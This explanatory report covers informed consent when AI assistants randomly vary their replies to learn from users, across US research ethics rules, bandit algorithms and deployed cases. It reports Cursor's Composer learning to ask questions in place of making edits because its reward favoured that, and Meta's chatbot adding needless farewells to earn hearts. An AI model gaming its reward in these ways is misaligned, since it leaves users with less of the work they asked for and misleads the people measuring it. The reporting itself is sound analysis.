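# Informed Consent When an AI Assistant Experiments on Its Users

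## What do the Belmont principles and the US rules built on them require?

An AI assistant receives the same request from two users. It randomly asks one of them a probing question and gives the other a plain answer, and the company that runs it learns from how both conversations go. Neither user knows that the reply was chosen at random.

Two texts supply the basic American standards for research on people. The Belmont Report of 1979 states ethical principles, and the Common Rule, a federal regulation built on those principles, sets out what investigators and their institutions must do. An experiment can wrong its subjects even if the regulation doesn't cover it, and falling under the regulation doesn't mean that an experiment wrongs anyone.

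### The Belmont Report and its three principles

The National Research Act of July 1974 created a national commission and gave it the task of identifying the ethical principles that should underlie research on human subjects. Its eleven members included physicians, lawyers, ethicists and the president of the National Council of Negro Women. They met for four days in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center, which gave the Belmont Report its name, and deliberated monthly over nearly four years. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the full text, dated 18 April 1979.

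The commissioners began from a history of abuse. Experiments on concentration camp prisoners had led to the Nuremberg Code, a set of standards for judging the doctors and scientists responsible, which became the model for many later codes. In the United States, investigators in the Tuskegee syphilis study had observed the untreated disease in disadvantaged rural black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. The commissioners found that specific rules often fit complex situations badly, sometimes conflict, and are frequently hard to interpret. They therefore set out broader principles as a basis for writing and criticising such rules, though they did not expect the principles to settle every case.

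Respect for persons, the first of the three principles, means treating people as autonomous agents who can deliberate about their goals and act on their conclusions. It also means protecting people whose autonomy is diminished by immaturity, illness or severe limits on their liberty. Withholding information that someone needs for a considered judgement, without a compelling reason, is a failure of respect. The requirement of informed consent comes from this principle. The duties to respect autonomy and to protect people can conflict. Prisoners, for example, should have the chance to volunteer for research, but prison conditions may subtly push them into studies they would otherwise refuse. The commissioners admitted that respect for persons is then a reason both to let prisoners choose and to protect them.

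The commissioners meant beneficence as an obligation, although the word often suggests kindness beyond the call of duty. They gave it two rules, which are to do no harm and to maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. They recognised that investigators must learn what is harmful before they can avoid it, and that somebody may have to bear a risk while they learn. To apply the principle, investigators must systematically assess risks and benefits. Risk includes both the chance of a harm and its severity, and the harm may be psychological, physical, legal, social or economic. Investigators should reduce risks to those the research needs, and should ask whether they need human subjects at all. Effects on the subjects normally count for more than effects on other people. The interests of other people can sometimes be enough to justify a risk, but only if the investigators have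 protected the subjects' rights.

Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most research subjects were poor ward patients, while better care went mainly to private patients. Justice requires investigators to select subjects fairly, both as individuals and as groups. An investigator should not offer promising studies only to favoured patients, or pick people regarded as undesirable for risky ones. Even an investigator who treats every individual fairly may keep drawing on one group, such as welfare patients or people in institutions, because its members are easy to reach or manipulate. The commissioners considered this unjust too, unless the problem under study gives a reason for choosing that group.

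None of these requirements can substitute for another. The consent requirement comes mainly from respect for persons, and the requirement to assess risks comes mainly from beneficence. A study that harms nobody can therefore still fail to respect its subjects if the investigators withheld information the subjects needed to decide whether to take part. A signed consent form also doesn't make a reckless study acceptable.

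### The elements of consent

The Belmont Report breaks consent down into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

Most research codes already listed what to disclose to subjects: the procedure and its purposes, the risks and expected benefits, any alternative treatments, and an offer to answer questions and to let the subject withdraw at any time. A list does not show how much detail is enough, so the commissioners considered two existing tests before suggesting their own. The first, often used in medical practice, was to disclose whatever practitioners in the field commonly tell people. This cannot work for research, which takes place precisely where no common understanding exists. The second, from malpractice law, was to disclose what reasonable people would wish to know when deciding about their care. The commissioners thought this too weak because a research subject is in essence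 a volunteer, and may want to know considerably more about the risks than a patient who needs treatment.

The Belmont Report tentatively suggests a standard of "the reasonable volunteer". Subjects should learn enough to decide whether they wish to help further knowledge, knowing that they do not need the procedure and that it may not be fully understood. Even when they stand to gain, they should understand the range of risk and that they are free to decline. The report also accepts that full disclosure would spoil some studies, and it allows investigators to withhold information about certain features of the research on strict conditions, including an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate.

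Investigators share responsibility with subjects for making sure that subjects understand what they are told. Providing the facts is not enough if the presentation is rushed or disorganised, or leaves too little time for thought and questions. Investigators must adapt the explanation to the subject's capacities and check that the subject has understood it. This duty is stronger when the risks are more serious, and a written or oral test may sometimes be suitable.

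Voluntary consent must be free of coercion and undue influence. Coercion is an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally makes to another to obtain compliance. Undue influence is an offer of an excessive or improper reward, or some other overture, made for the same purpose. An inducement that would ordinarily be acceptable can become undue when the subject is especially vulnerable. The Belmont Report concedes that no precise line separates justifiable persuasion from undue influence, but it identifies some clear cases, such as threatening to withdraw health services to which a person is otherwise entitled.

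### The Common Rule and the review board

The Belmont Report is not a regulation. The commissioners made no specific proposals for administrative action and asked the department to adopt the whole text as its policy. HHS says the department revised and expanded its rules on human subjects in the late 1970s and early 1980s on the basis of the report and the commission's other work. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), HHS issued the Common Rule on 18 June 1991, so called because 15 other agencies adopted the same text. The rule is Subpart A of Part 46 in Title 45 of the federal code (45 CFR 46). Further subparts add protections for pregnant women, prisoners and children.

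According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), an overview for Congress, the Common Rule governs federally supported research on human subjects. Research here means work that aims at generalizable knowledge, or findings that should hold beyond the people studied.

An institutional review board, or IRB, must approve such research before the first subject takes part. This committee, rather than the investigators, decides whether the study protects its subjects' rights and welfare, whether the risks are reasonable and whether the consent is adequate. One condition for approval is that the investigators will obtain and document consent. The IRB can require changes, set constraints or refuse approval. Its minutes must record how many members voted each way, the basis for any refusal or required change,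 and a summary of the disputed issues. If a federal agency supports the study, the institution must certify the IRB's approval, and the research may not begin until the agency has received that certification.

The consent rules themselves stand in section 46.116, and all three Belmont elements are recognisable in the text that the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) prints. Before involving anyone in research, an investigator must obtain that person's legally effective informed consent, or the consent of a legally authorized representative. The investigator must:

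- state that the study is research, and explain its purposes, its procedures and how long the subject's part in it will last;
- describe the reasonably foreseeable risks and discomforts, the benefits, any advantageous alternatives, and how far the records will stay confidential;
- name someone who can answer questions about the research and about subjects' rights;
- make clear that taking part is voluntary, and that the subject may refuse or stop at any time without penalty.

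For comprehension, the consent text must start with the key information, use understandable language, and help people see why they might or might not want to join, rather than just list unconnected facts. For voluntariness, the investigator must give people enough opportunity to consider whether to join and must minimise the possibility of coercion or undue influence. The consent text also may not contain language by which subjects appear to give up their legal rights. Subjects normally sign an IRB-approved form, on paper or electronically, and receive a copy.

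The regulation differs from the Belmont Report in how it words the standard for how much to disclose. Investigators must provide the information that "a reasonable person would want to have" in order to decide whether to participate. This resembles the malpractice standard that the commissioners found insufficient, but that standard applied to patients choosing care, and the regulation applies to people deciding whether to join a study. In practice, this probably brings the legal test close to Belmont's "reasonable volunteer" standard, although the regulation lacks the reminder that the subject does not need the procedure.

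### Minimal risk and the waiver of consent

An IRB can excuse investigators from seeking consent if the research meets certain conditions, the first of which is that the risk be minimal. *Definitions for purposes of this policy*, a section of the HHS regulation, defines risk as minimal when "the probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort anticipated in the research" are no greater, "in and of themselves", than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or during "routine physical or psychological examinations or tests".

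Under this definition, discomfort counts as well as harm, so a study can exceed minimal risk without injuring anyone. Probability and magnitude both matter, so an unlikely harm may still be too large. The comparison is with ordinary life or a routine examination, and the value of the research does not affect it. The definition does not specify whose daily life sets the level.

Section 46.116(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations gives the conditions for a general waiver. The IRB must find, and document, that all five hold:

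1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The investigators could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver or alteration they are asking for.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens (samples such as blood or tissue), the investigators could not practicably do it with that material in a non-identifiable form.
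4. Doing without consent, or changing it, will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects or their legally authorized representatives will receive additional pertinent information after taking part.

So low risk alone does not remove the need for consent. Under the fourth condition, the IRB must consider rights as well as welfare, so a harmless study could still fail it. Under the second, the IRB must ask whether the investigators really need the waiver. The Congressional Research Service shortens the list to minimal risk, rights and welfare, and practicability. This leaves out the condition on telling subjects afterwards, which is the closest the waiver provision comes to requiring a debriefing.

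Under the same five conditions, an IRB may alter consent instead of waiving it. The investigators must still ask for consent, but the IRB lets them omit or change some or all of the listed items of information. The IRB may not remove or change the general requirements, so people must still have a proper opportunity to consider whether to take part, the language must be understandable, and the investigators may not ask people to sign away legal rights. A full waiver removes these requirements too.

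### The version now in force

The Common Rule stayed almost unchanged from 1991 until January 2017, when HHS and 15 other departments and agencies published a major revision. According to HHS's history of the revision, general compliance began on 21 January 2019, after two delays. The wording above comes from this revised text, which officials call the 2018 Requirements. Many of the changes concern stored data and biological samples, because health research had come to rely more on existing records and less on direct contact with subjects.

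The 2018 version was in force when the Congressional Research Service updated its overview on 10 April 2026, and the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online code, still listed Subpart A in July. HHS is preparing a change. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026), which the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) keeps for its members, listed an HHS rule on research exemptions and IRB oversight at the proposed-rule stage in mid-July. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, quotes the department's argument that the present framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". HHS wants to reduce the burden on investigators and IRBs and focus protection on high-risk activities. Gill, a sharp critic of the administration, expects the department to narrow the meaning of undue influence as well, but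 wrote on 20 September that it had not yet published a proposal.

The rule was also absent from the 187 entries in the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*, a list of regulations awaiting White House review. The latest entries date from 4 December 2026, so the rule's absence shows only that no review was pending then. The 2018 version still appears to be the law, because even a published proposal would not change the current text until a final rule took effect.

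## How does an assistant run experiments through the questions it asks?

The Common Rule's consent provisions depend on investigators being able to describe a study before it starts. An experiment inside an AI assistant can be much smaller than a conventional study and much harder to describe. It may be a single question that the assistant asks one user because a random number fell in a certain range.

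Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for help with a letter to a landlord. The assistant could write the letter at once, or it could first ask what the tenant wants the letter to achieve. Engineers can guess which works better, but the direct way to find out is to try both on real users and compare the results.

### The loop

Each trial goes through the same six steps:

1. The software takes in the context, meaning the request, the conversation so far and whatever else the company lets it use, such as the user's history.
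2. It lists the moves available at that turn. Here they are writing the letter and asking the question.
3. An exploration policy picks one of them, usually at random. The chances tend to favour the move with the best record, and each move's chance is its selection probability.
4. The user reacts, perhaps by answering, by complaining or by closing the window.
5. The software converts the reaction into a number, the reward. A simple scheme gives 1 if the user accepts the letter and 0 otherwise.
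6. An algorithm uses the reward to update its estimate of how well that move works in that kind of context, which changes the chances that later users face.

Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit problem, after the gambler who must find the best of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") by playing them. *OLIVIA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formulates the problem for AI agents choosing their next action. In round n, the learner observes a context xₙ, takes an action aₙ and receives a reward rₙ for that action alone. The best action is the one with the highest expected reward in that context.

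The learner gets data only on the move it made. If it asks the tenant the question, nobody will see how the same conversation would have gone with an immediate letter. A policy that always chose the move with the best results so far could miss a better one indefinitely, so in some conversations it has to try moves that look worse.

### Four moves and a million conversations

Suppose the assistant has 1,000,000 eligible conversations a day and four possible ways to respond. It can answer at once. It can ask a clarifying question, such as whether the letter should be formal. It can ask a question that makes the user reason, such as how the landlord is likely to reply. Or it can ask a personal question, such as how the dispute has affected the tenant's sleep.

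The simplest exploration policy, which specialists call epsilon-greedy, uses the best-performing move 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four with equal chances. The leading move is in that random draw too, so its share is 95% plus a quarter of 5%, or 96.25%. Each of the others gets 1.25%, which is 12,500 conversations a day. Say that answering at once is the leader, and that the true success rates are as follows:

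| Move | Success rate | Conversations a day | Successes lost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 60% | 962,500 | 0 |
| Clarifying question | 55% | 12,500 | 625 |
| Question that makes the user reason | 50% | 12,500 | 1,250 |
| Personal question | 40% | 12,500 | 2,500 |

The total loss is the policy's regret. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, define regret as the gap in performance between the learner's choices and an ideal benchmark, typically the best single option. Here the calculation multiplies each move's conversations by its shortfall from the best success rate:

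12,500 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 4,375 successes a day.

The company gives up only about 0.7% of the 600,000 successes that an immediate answer in every conversation would have produced, but each day 37,500 conversations receive a move that ranks below the best on the policy's own figures. Somebody with one eligible conversation a day has about a 68% chance of getting at least one such move within a month, and about a 97% chance within three months. Regret also measures only what the reward measures. If success means that the tenant accepted the letter, a tenant who found the question about sleep intrusive but accepted the letter anyway is recorded as a success.

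One day is enough to settle the overall ranking, because with 12,500 trials the margin of error on a success rate is under one percentage point, and the closest rival is five points behind. Yet until somebody turns off the 5% rule, it results in another 4,375 lost successes each day. Engineers have reasons to leave it on. Users and models change, so an old ranking may become outdated. The best move may also differ between contexts, and splitting the conversations by context leaves fewer trials in each. With 1,000 equally common kinds of request, each lesser move would get only 12 or 13 trials a day in each kind, and it would take about a month to distinguish a five-point gap from chance.

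### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, an idea from 1933, replaces the fixed 5% with probabilities that depend on the results so far. Each move's chance of being chosen equals the probability, given those results, that it is the best move. *What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for rewards of 0 or 1. The algorithm keeps two numbers for each move, α and β. Both start at 1, a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 1 to β. To choose a move, the algorithm draws a random success rate for each one from its Beta distribution, a curve that is defined by α and β and narrows as results accumulate. It then takes the move with the highest draw.

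If two moves have been tried 100 times each, one with 60 successes and the other with 50, their curves, Beta(61, 41) and Beta(51, 51), still overlap. A random draw from the weaker-looking move's curve is the higher of the two about 8% of the time, so the assistant uses that move in about 8% of the next conversations. If the moves instead had 600 and 500 successes in 1,000 trials each, the weaker-looking move's share would drop to a few in a million.

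Exploration thus fades automatically. It affects the earliest users most, because all four moves in the example are equally likely before any results arrive. The probability that the assistant picks a given move on Friday depends on how other people's conversations went on Thursday.

Song and colleagues tried this on the public. Their small humanoid robot, which used a language model for its dialogue, gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and met visitors more than 1,400 times. At the start of each encounter, Thompson sampling picked one of six speaking styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers. The team ran the experiment with three different rewards, and the robot learned something different from each:

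- When the reward was a high rating from the visitor, the policy chose normal-speed, detailed speech in half of the encounters, although normal-speed, concise speech ended with the highest success rate.
- When the reward was a goodbye or a thank-you, normal-speed, concise speech led on both counts. Detailed speech at slow or fast speed failed all 17 times the robot used it.
- When the reward was a conversation of at least two exchanges, the policy chose slow, concise speech most often.

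A university ethics committee approved the study, and visitors could ask the team to remove them from the video data. For the four-move assistant, "success" could equally mean a thank-you, a longer conversation or a return visit the next day, and each definition might favour a different question. A user would therefore need to know which reward the experiment uses.

A system can explore without choosing at random. OLIVIA, built by Yu and colleagues, adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus is larger for actions with less data. Yu and colleagues note that the noise in Thompson sampling can be harder to diagnose in a deployed system. They tested OLIVIA on benchmarks, not live users. But a user who got a personal question because of such a bonus would still have got it partly so that the system could learn, and the absence of a random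 draw would make little difference to that user.

### A/B tests, ordinary randomness and stored logs

Companies more often compare versions of a product with A/B tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested new models for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta randomly assigned users to the new model or the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the groups over seven days. The most successful models raised engagement breadth, which measures how many users were active, by up to 8.8%, and engagement depth, which measures how much those users did, by up to 19.4%.

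A bandit does not necessarily lose more successes per day than an A/B test. In the example, a fixed test that spread 5% of conversations evenly over the four moves and gave the rest an immediate answer would lose the same 4,375 successes. But the company could describe an A/B test to users in advance, because it compares finished versions at constant odds and usually has a planned end. A bandit's odds change with the results, and it may have no end date. It can also switch moves from one conversation to the next, whereas an A/B test usually keeps each user on one version.

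Language models also involve chance when nobody is experimenting with them. A model generates text by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, from a range of likely ones, so two people who type the same request often get different replies. This variation becomes an experiment when the company compares the outcomes, by recording how users react to the different replies and training the model on those reactions. The model may draw words the same way whether or not the company does this, so an outsider could not tell from the replies alone whether an experiment was under way.

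Training on stored logs is different because the company learns from past conversations. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users could mark a reply with a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a model on a million logged examples to predict which replies would earn a heart, then trained the chatbot to score well on that prediction. They ran a live A/B test only afterwards, with three versions that each handled at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and by 28% in the aggressive one. Too much of this training also produced needless farewells that were likely to earn hearts, such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

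Engineers want to randomise because logs of non-random choices can be misleading. If an assistant asks clarifying questions only when a request is vague, those conversations will tend to go worse whether or not the questions help. Choosing at random whether to ask breaks the link between vague requests and questions. Engineers can also record the probability of each choice and use it to correct for unequal odds. In the four-move example, each conversation that got a personal question had a 1.25% chance of getting it, so it counts 80 times in an estimate of what would happen if everyone got that question.

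### Live training at Cursor

The programming tool Cursor shows how ordinary randomness can serve as exploration. Its Tab feature predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit, handling more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that they trained it with reinforcement learning (RL), or learning from rewards. Their method works by "allowing the policy to behave randomly", observing which actions earn high or low rewards, and making the successful ones more likely.

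They illustrate it with a simple reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing when p is below 25%.

This method needs data from the version of the model being trained, so stored logs from older versions would not have been enough. After each update, the company has to give users the new version and collect data again. One cycle took between an hour and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

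Cursor then applied a similar approach to Composer, its coding assistant. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Engineers collect billions of tokens (the units of text a model handles) from users' interactions with the current version, turn users' reactions into rewards, adjust the model, check it against a set of tests and release it. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

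This training also changed the questions Composer asked. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the score, while a question carried no such risk. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions were surely useful, and Jackson and colleagues say they want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking instead of editing, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the engineers had not noticed and changed the reward.

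Cursor ended up testing whether programmers would put up with more questions, though nobody there had set out to. The case shows that a company can run an experiment through its assistant's questions without planning one. A review of what the company planned would have missed this experiment, and only monitoring after release revealed it.

### Randomised help for a million students

The largest public example of a company or charity varying its help at random is a tutoring system. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the CK-12 Foundation, a non-profit that offers free online courses to schoolchildren. When a student got a practice question wrong, the system gave one form of help or none before the second attempt. Depending on the question, the help could be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, some definitions,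 the first letter of the answer, or the removal of a wrong option.

Between August 2022 and May 2023, the system chose among the options at random with equal probability, first in biology and then in five other science courses. It made more than 23.8 million of these choices for about a million middle and high school students. It therefore explored in 100% of cases, compared with 5% in the four-move example.

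On one biology question, students' results could depend heavily on which help they were randomly assigned. Of the students who saw a paragraph from the lesson, 77.4% got the answer right on the second attempt, against 31.3% of those who got no help. One of the two hints raised the rate to 69.3%, but the other hint and the definitions left students at about 25%, slightly below the no-help group. Experts had written all of this material, and many of their aids across the biology course worked no better than giving no help. The team therefore had good reason to think that expert judgement could not replace the experiment.

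The researchers then used the data to select the best option for each question. Success on the second attempt made up 40% of the reward, and an estimate of the student's ability over the whole session made up the other 60%. Where the data were too noisy, they used the second attempt alone. They compared the learned policy with random choice in a live A/B test with more than 166,000 sessions. The learned policy raised the share of correct second attempts in every course, from 58.5% to 68.3% in biology and from 52.8% to 56.8% in physics. In biology, it also raised the share of sessions in which students reached the practice target from 67.6% to 71.2%.

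Schmucker and colleagues collected data at fixed odds, trained the policy offline and then tested it. Although the study's title mentions bandits, its live experiments did not adapt from one student to the next, and they left adaptive sampling during live use to future work. They also warned that adaptive bandits can produce more false discoveries than conventional randomised experiments. They describe an earlier tutoring experiment in which Prihar's team used Thompson sampling on 2,923 questions. It performed only slightly better than random choice, which Prihar's team attributed to having an average of just 6.5 samples per form of help.

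Personalisation added little. The CK-12 team examined roughly 7,500 forms of help and found only three cases in which tailoring the choice to the student significantly improved the second attempt, and one in which it improved the ability estimate. Most of the practice questions tested recall, so the result may not apply to open conversation, where people's needs vary more. But it weakens the argument that an assistant must keep exploring to find the right question for each kind of user.

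### Do deployed assistants randomise their questions?

No company appears to have published an account of a general-purpose AI assistant that uses a bandit algorithm to choose, in each conversation, whether to answer, ask for clarification or ask something personal. Companies publish some fixed tests, and OpenAI has acknowledged A/B-testing the GPT-4o update it released in April 2025, but those tests compare whole models and do not isolate the effect of the assistant's questions.

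The closest published test of a single conversational move concerns offers of human help. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports an A/B test of a new design for a working conversational assistant, with 1,328 users on the old version and 1,346 on the new one. The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. Transfers to humans stayed about the same, at 8.56% and 8.20%, so most of the offers that disappeared probably had not led to transfers. Each user stayed with one version, and the odds of being assigned to each version were not adjusted based on the results.

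Researchers have randomised clarifying questions, but with people they recruited for the purpose. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions. The assistant asked some of them clarifying questions before it responded and gave the others a response straight away. An ethics committee approved the experiment. Health researchers likewise run adaptive trials with their participants' consent.

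The lack of published cases is weak evidence about what companies do, since they have no general duty to report product experiments and may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. There is also little technical obstacle to running such experiments, because the larger companies already assign users to groups at random and record their reactions, and the basic form of Thompson sampling needs only two running counts per move.

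Under the Belmont Report, investigators should ask whether they need human subjects at all, and some of these questions may not require them. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to choose between answering directly, covering several interpretations and asking a clarifying question, with a second AI model playing the user. The assistant's reward was the accuracy of the outcome minus a set penalty for each question and each word.

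In their account of Composer, Jackson and colleagues give the case for training with real users: a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and simulated users introduce errors into the training. The strength of that case probably depends on what the assistant is testing. A simulated tenant can show whether asking about the letter's tone leads to a better letter, but it is a much poorer guide to whether a real tenant would mind being asked about their sleep.

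## Do the US federal research rules apply to a company's experiment on its own users?

The federal rules usually don't apply, mainly because the Common Rule normally doesn't cover a company that pays for its own experiment, even when the experiment fits the rule's definition of human-subjects research. *There Oughta Be a Law* (2020), a law article using health research on mobile devices as its example, examines the different things people can mean when they say that the rule "applies". For an AI assistant, it helps to ask separately whether the experiment fits the definitions and whether the federal government has authority over the people running it.

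The four-move assistant, which picks its response to the tenant at random in 5% of conversations, can serve as the example again.

### Is the experiment research?

HHS defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The experiment is clearly systematic, because the software follows fixed rules throughout, and the definition includes testing and evaluation. A company cannot avoid the definition by calling the assistant a service, because the definition allows for service programs that include research. HHS lists four kinds of activity that do not count as research: scholarship and journalism about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and national security operations. Product testing is not on the list, so a company that claims its experiment is not research has to argue that it falls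 outside the general definition.

The company's best argument is that it wants to know whether its own assistant should ask its own users about their sleep, and it can argue that the aim is to improve a product, not to produce knowledge. But the result is useful to the company only if it also holds for future users, who were not in the sample, so the finding is meant to generalize in a statistician's sense. The regulation doesn't define "generalizable", and if predictions about future customers were enough, nearly every A/B test would be research, as would a restaurant's trial of two menus. It seems more workable to count an experiment as research only if the investigators want to add to what a wider field knows. On that reading, two teams could run identical code on identical users, and only the team that hoped to learn something about people in general would be doing research, though whether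 that difference should matter morally is a separate question.

The word "designed" refers to what the company planned at the start, so publishing the results a year later doesn't turn a product test into research. A scientific paper can still be evidence that the company intended to do research all along. Cursor's accidental experiment with clarifying questions is harder to classify, because the training was systematic but nobody had designed the experiment.

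### Is the user a human subject?

A human subject, as HHS defines the term, is a living individual about whom an investigator does at least one of two things in the course of research:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with that person, and uses or analyses it;
- obtains, uses or analyses identifiable private information.

Identity matters only under the second item. A company that strips the names from its logs can therefore still have human subjects if it got the information by varying what people saw. The second item could also cover training on stored conversations, even if the company never randomly varied what people saw, because people share private details with an assistant for a purpose and may reasonably expect that nobody will publish them.

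The information must be about the person. A tenant's answer to the personal question qualifies because it describes how the tenant has been sleeping. Simple acceptance rates are less clear, because the company could argue with some justification that a tenant's acceptance of a letter is information about the letter.

The regulation defines "interaction" as communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject. Its text does not settle whether a message from an AI assistant qualifies, but the better reading is probably that the engineers communicate with users through the assistant, as a researcher communicates through a mailed questionnaire. In its guidance on which institutions must comply, HHS counts "protocol dictated communication" and the administering of questionnaires as interaction, and an exploration policy is a protocol that dictates communication. The argument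 against this reading is that the software is not an investigator, and no employee writes the question or necessarily reads the reply.

The company would gain little by winning this argument, because "intervention" includes manipulating a subject's environment for research purposes. HHS's examples are controlling light or sound, presenting sensory stimuli and orchestrating social interactions. In recommendations that HHS (2017) published, a federal advisory committee on research protections considered a study in which researchers change the timing of a Walk/Don't Walk signal and film the pedestrians. The committee treated this as research involving an intervention, though nobody speaks to the pedestrians. A question addressed to one person on a screen is a more direct manipulation than a change in a traffic signal's timing. If the four-move experiment is research, its users are very likely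 human subjects.

### When does the federal government have authority?

An experiment that meets both definitions falls under the Common Rule only if a federal agency conducts or supports it, or if it is "otherwise subject to regulation" by an agency that has acted to apply the policy to such research. That wording comes from *To what does this policy apply?*, the Social Security Administration's copy of the shared text. An agency's general regulation of the company's business is therefore not enough to bring the experiment under the rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Food and Drug Administration has its own rules on human subjects for studies of medical products. Those rules might apply to an assistant that a company wants to sell as a medical device, but they would not apply to a tool for writing to landlords.

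Institutions could once volunteer their privately funded research for federal oversight. A university or company engaged in federally supported research must give a written assurance that it will comply with the rule. The standard form used to include a box that extended this promise to all of the institution's research, whoever paid for it. According to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, ticking the box allowed the office to oversee privately funded studies too. OHRP had planned to remove the box, and its *Assurance Process Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* records that it updated the form in March 2026. CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, describes the removal as one of the most notable changes. An institution can still review its other research under the same standards, but only as its own policy, without OHRP's oversight.

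### What if a grant, a professor or a journal comes in?

A federal grant changes the answer most. Suppose HHS gives a university a grant to study which questions help tenants, and the company runs the whole experiment. Under HHS's guidance, receiving the award makes the university "engaged" in the research, even if none of its staff deals with a user, so it needs an assurance and IRB approval. The company is engaged as well, because its assistant asks the questions being studied. HHS makes an exception for commercial services such as routine blood analysis, but not for a business that administers the intervention under study. The company would need its own assurance, though it could rely on another institution's IRB. The guidance dates from 2008 and is not binding, but HHS says it still reflects the office's general thinking.

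Adding a professor but no federal money to a company's experiment does not change whether the federal rules apply. The university's own policy may still apply, and the university can use the federal concept of engagement to decide whether its IRB should review the work. Under HHS's tests, a university is engaged in the research if its professor obtains identifiable conversations for it. The university is not engaged if the professor only helps write the paper, or receives only coded records and cannot get the key that links them to names.

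Neither list includes designing the experiment. A professor might choose the four moves and the reward, hand the plan to the company and see only the totals. HHS's general test depends on whose employees obtained the data or the subjects' consent, which suggests that the university would not be engaged, even though the professor's decisions shaped what happened to the users. The law professor James Grimmelmann, writing in The Laboratorium (2015), warned of "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution outsources enough of the work to an unregulated one to avoid both review and informed consent.

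A journal can set its own conditions for publishing an experiment, but it has no federal authority. Academics can publish data from experiments that a company has already finished. *The Upworthy Research Archive* provides the results of 32,487 experiments by the media company Upworthy. Cornell University's IRB determined that federal research rules did not apply to the project, because the data contained no information about individuals and Upworthy had run the experiments alone, years before the academics became involved.

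### The exemption for benign behavioural interventions

Even research that receives federal money may be exempt from most of the rule's requirements. The exemption closest to the four-move experiment is section 46.104(d)(3), which covers "benign behavioral interventions". In SSA's copy of the text, this exemption applies to adults who give verbal or written responses or appear in audiovisual recordings, and only if the subject "prospectively agrees to the intervention and information collection". The investigators must also meet one of three privacy conditions, for example by recording the answers so that subjects can't readily be identified.

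Because the exemption requires people to agree in advance, it doesn't cover an experiment run without their knowledge, however mild. The advisory committee concluded that the exemption covers only people who know they are taking part in research, so it doesn't cover the pedestrians at the altered signal unless they agreed beforehand.

Agreement need not amount to full informed consent. In the committee's view, people may count as having agreed if they are simply told that a computer task will collect research data and then choose to complete it. Investigators can even hide the purpose of the study. The committee gave the example of restaurant customers who agree to join a study and fill in a survey after their meal. The researchers randomly assign them to see a suggested service charge or no suggestion, and tell them only that they will learn some aspects of the research at the end. An assistant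 could do much the same with a notice at the start of a conversation, without revealing which question was random, so a company can't argue that asking for agreement would necessarily spoil the result. A line in terms of service that the user accepted years ago looks like much weaker evidence of agreement, since the committee wanted the agreement to be meaningful.

The four-move experiment would have trouble with other conditions too:

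- The subjects must be adults, so the company would have to keep teenagers out. The schoolchildren in the CK-12 tutoring study would not have qualified.
- The intervention must be brief, which the committee took to mean a few minutes to a few hours within a single day. It rejected a study that played music in nursing-home rooms every night for two weeks, although it considered the music benign. A tenant who returns for a month of randomised conversations presents the same difficulty.
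- Investigators must have no reason to expect that subjects will find the intervention offensive or embarrassing. A question about sleep might pass with most people, but a more intimate question might not.
- A reward based on whether the tenant closes the window or returns the next day does not clearly count as a written response. The committee rejected step counts from a fitness tracker because a device had recorded them.

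The committee's advice is not binding, and an IRB could interpret "brief" more generously. But it could hardly ignore the requirement that participants agree, because that is in the regulation itself. If the federal government paid for the four-move experiment, investigators who wanted to keep it secret would have to ask an IRB to waive consent under the five conditions in section 46.116(f). They might be able to avoid full review if they announced the experiment.

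### The Facebook emotional contagion study

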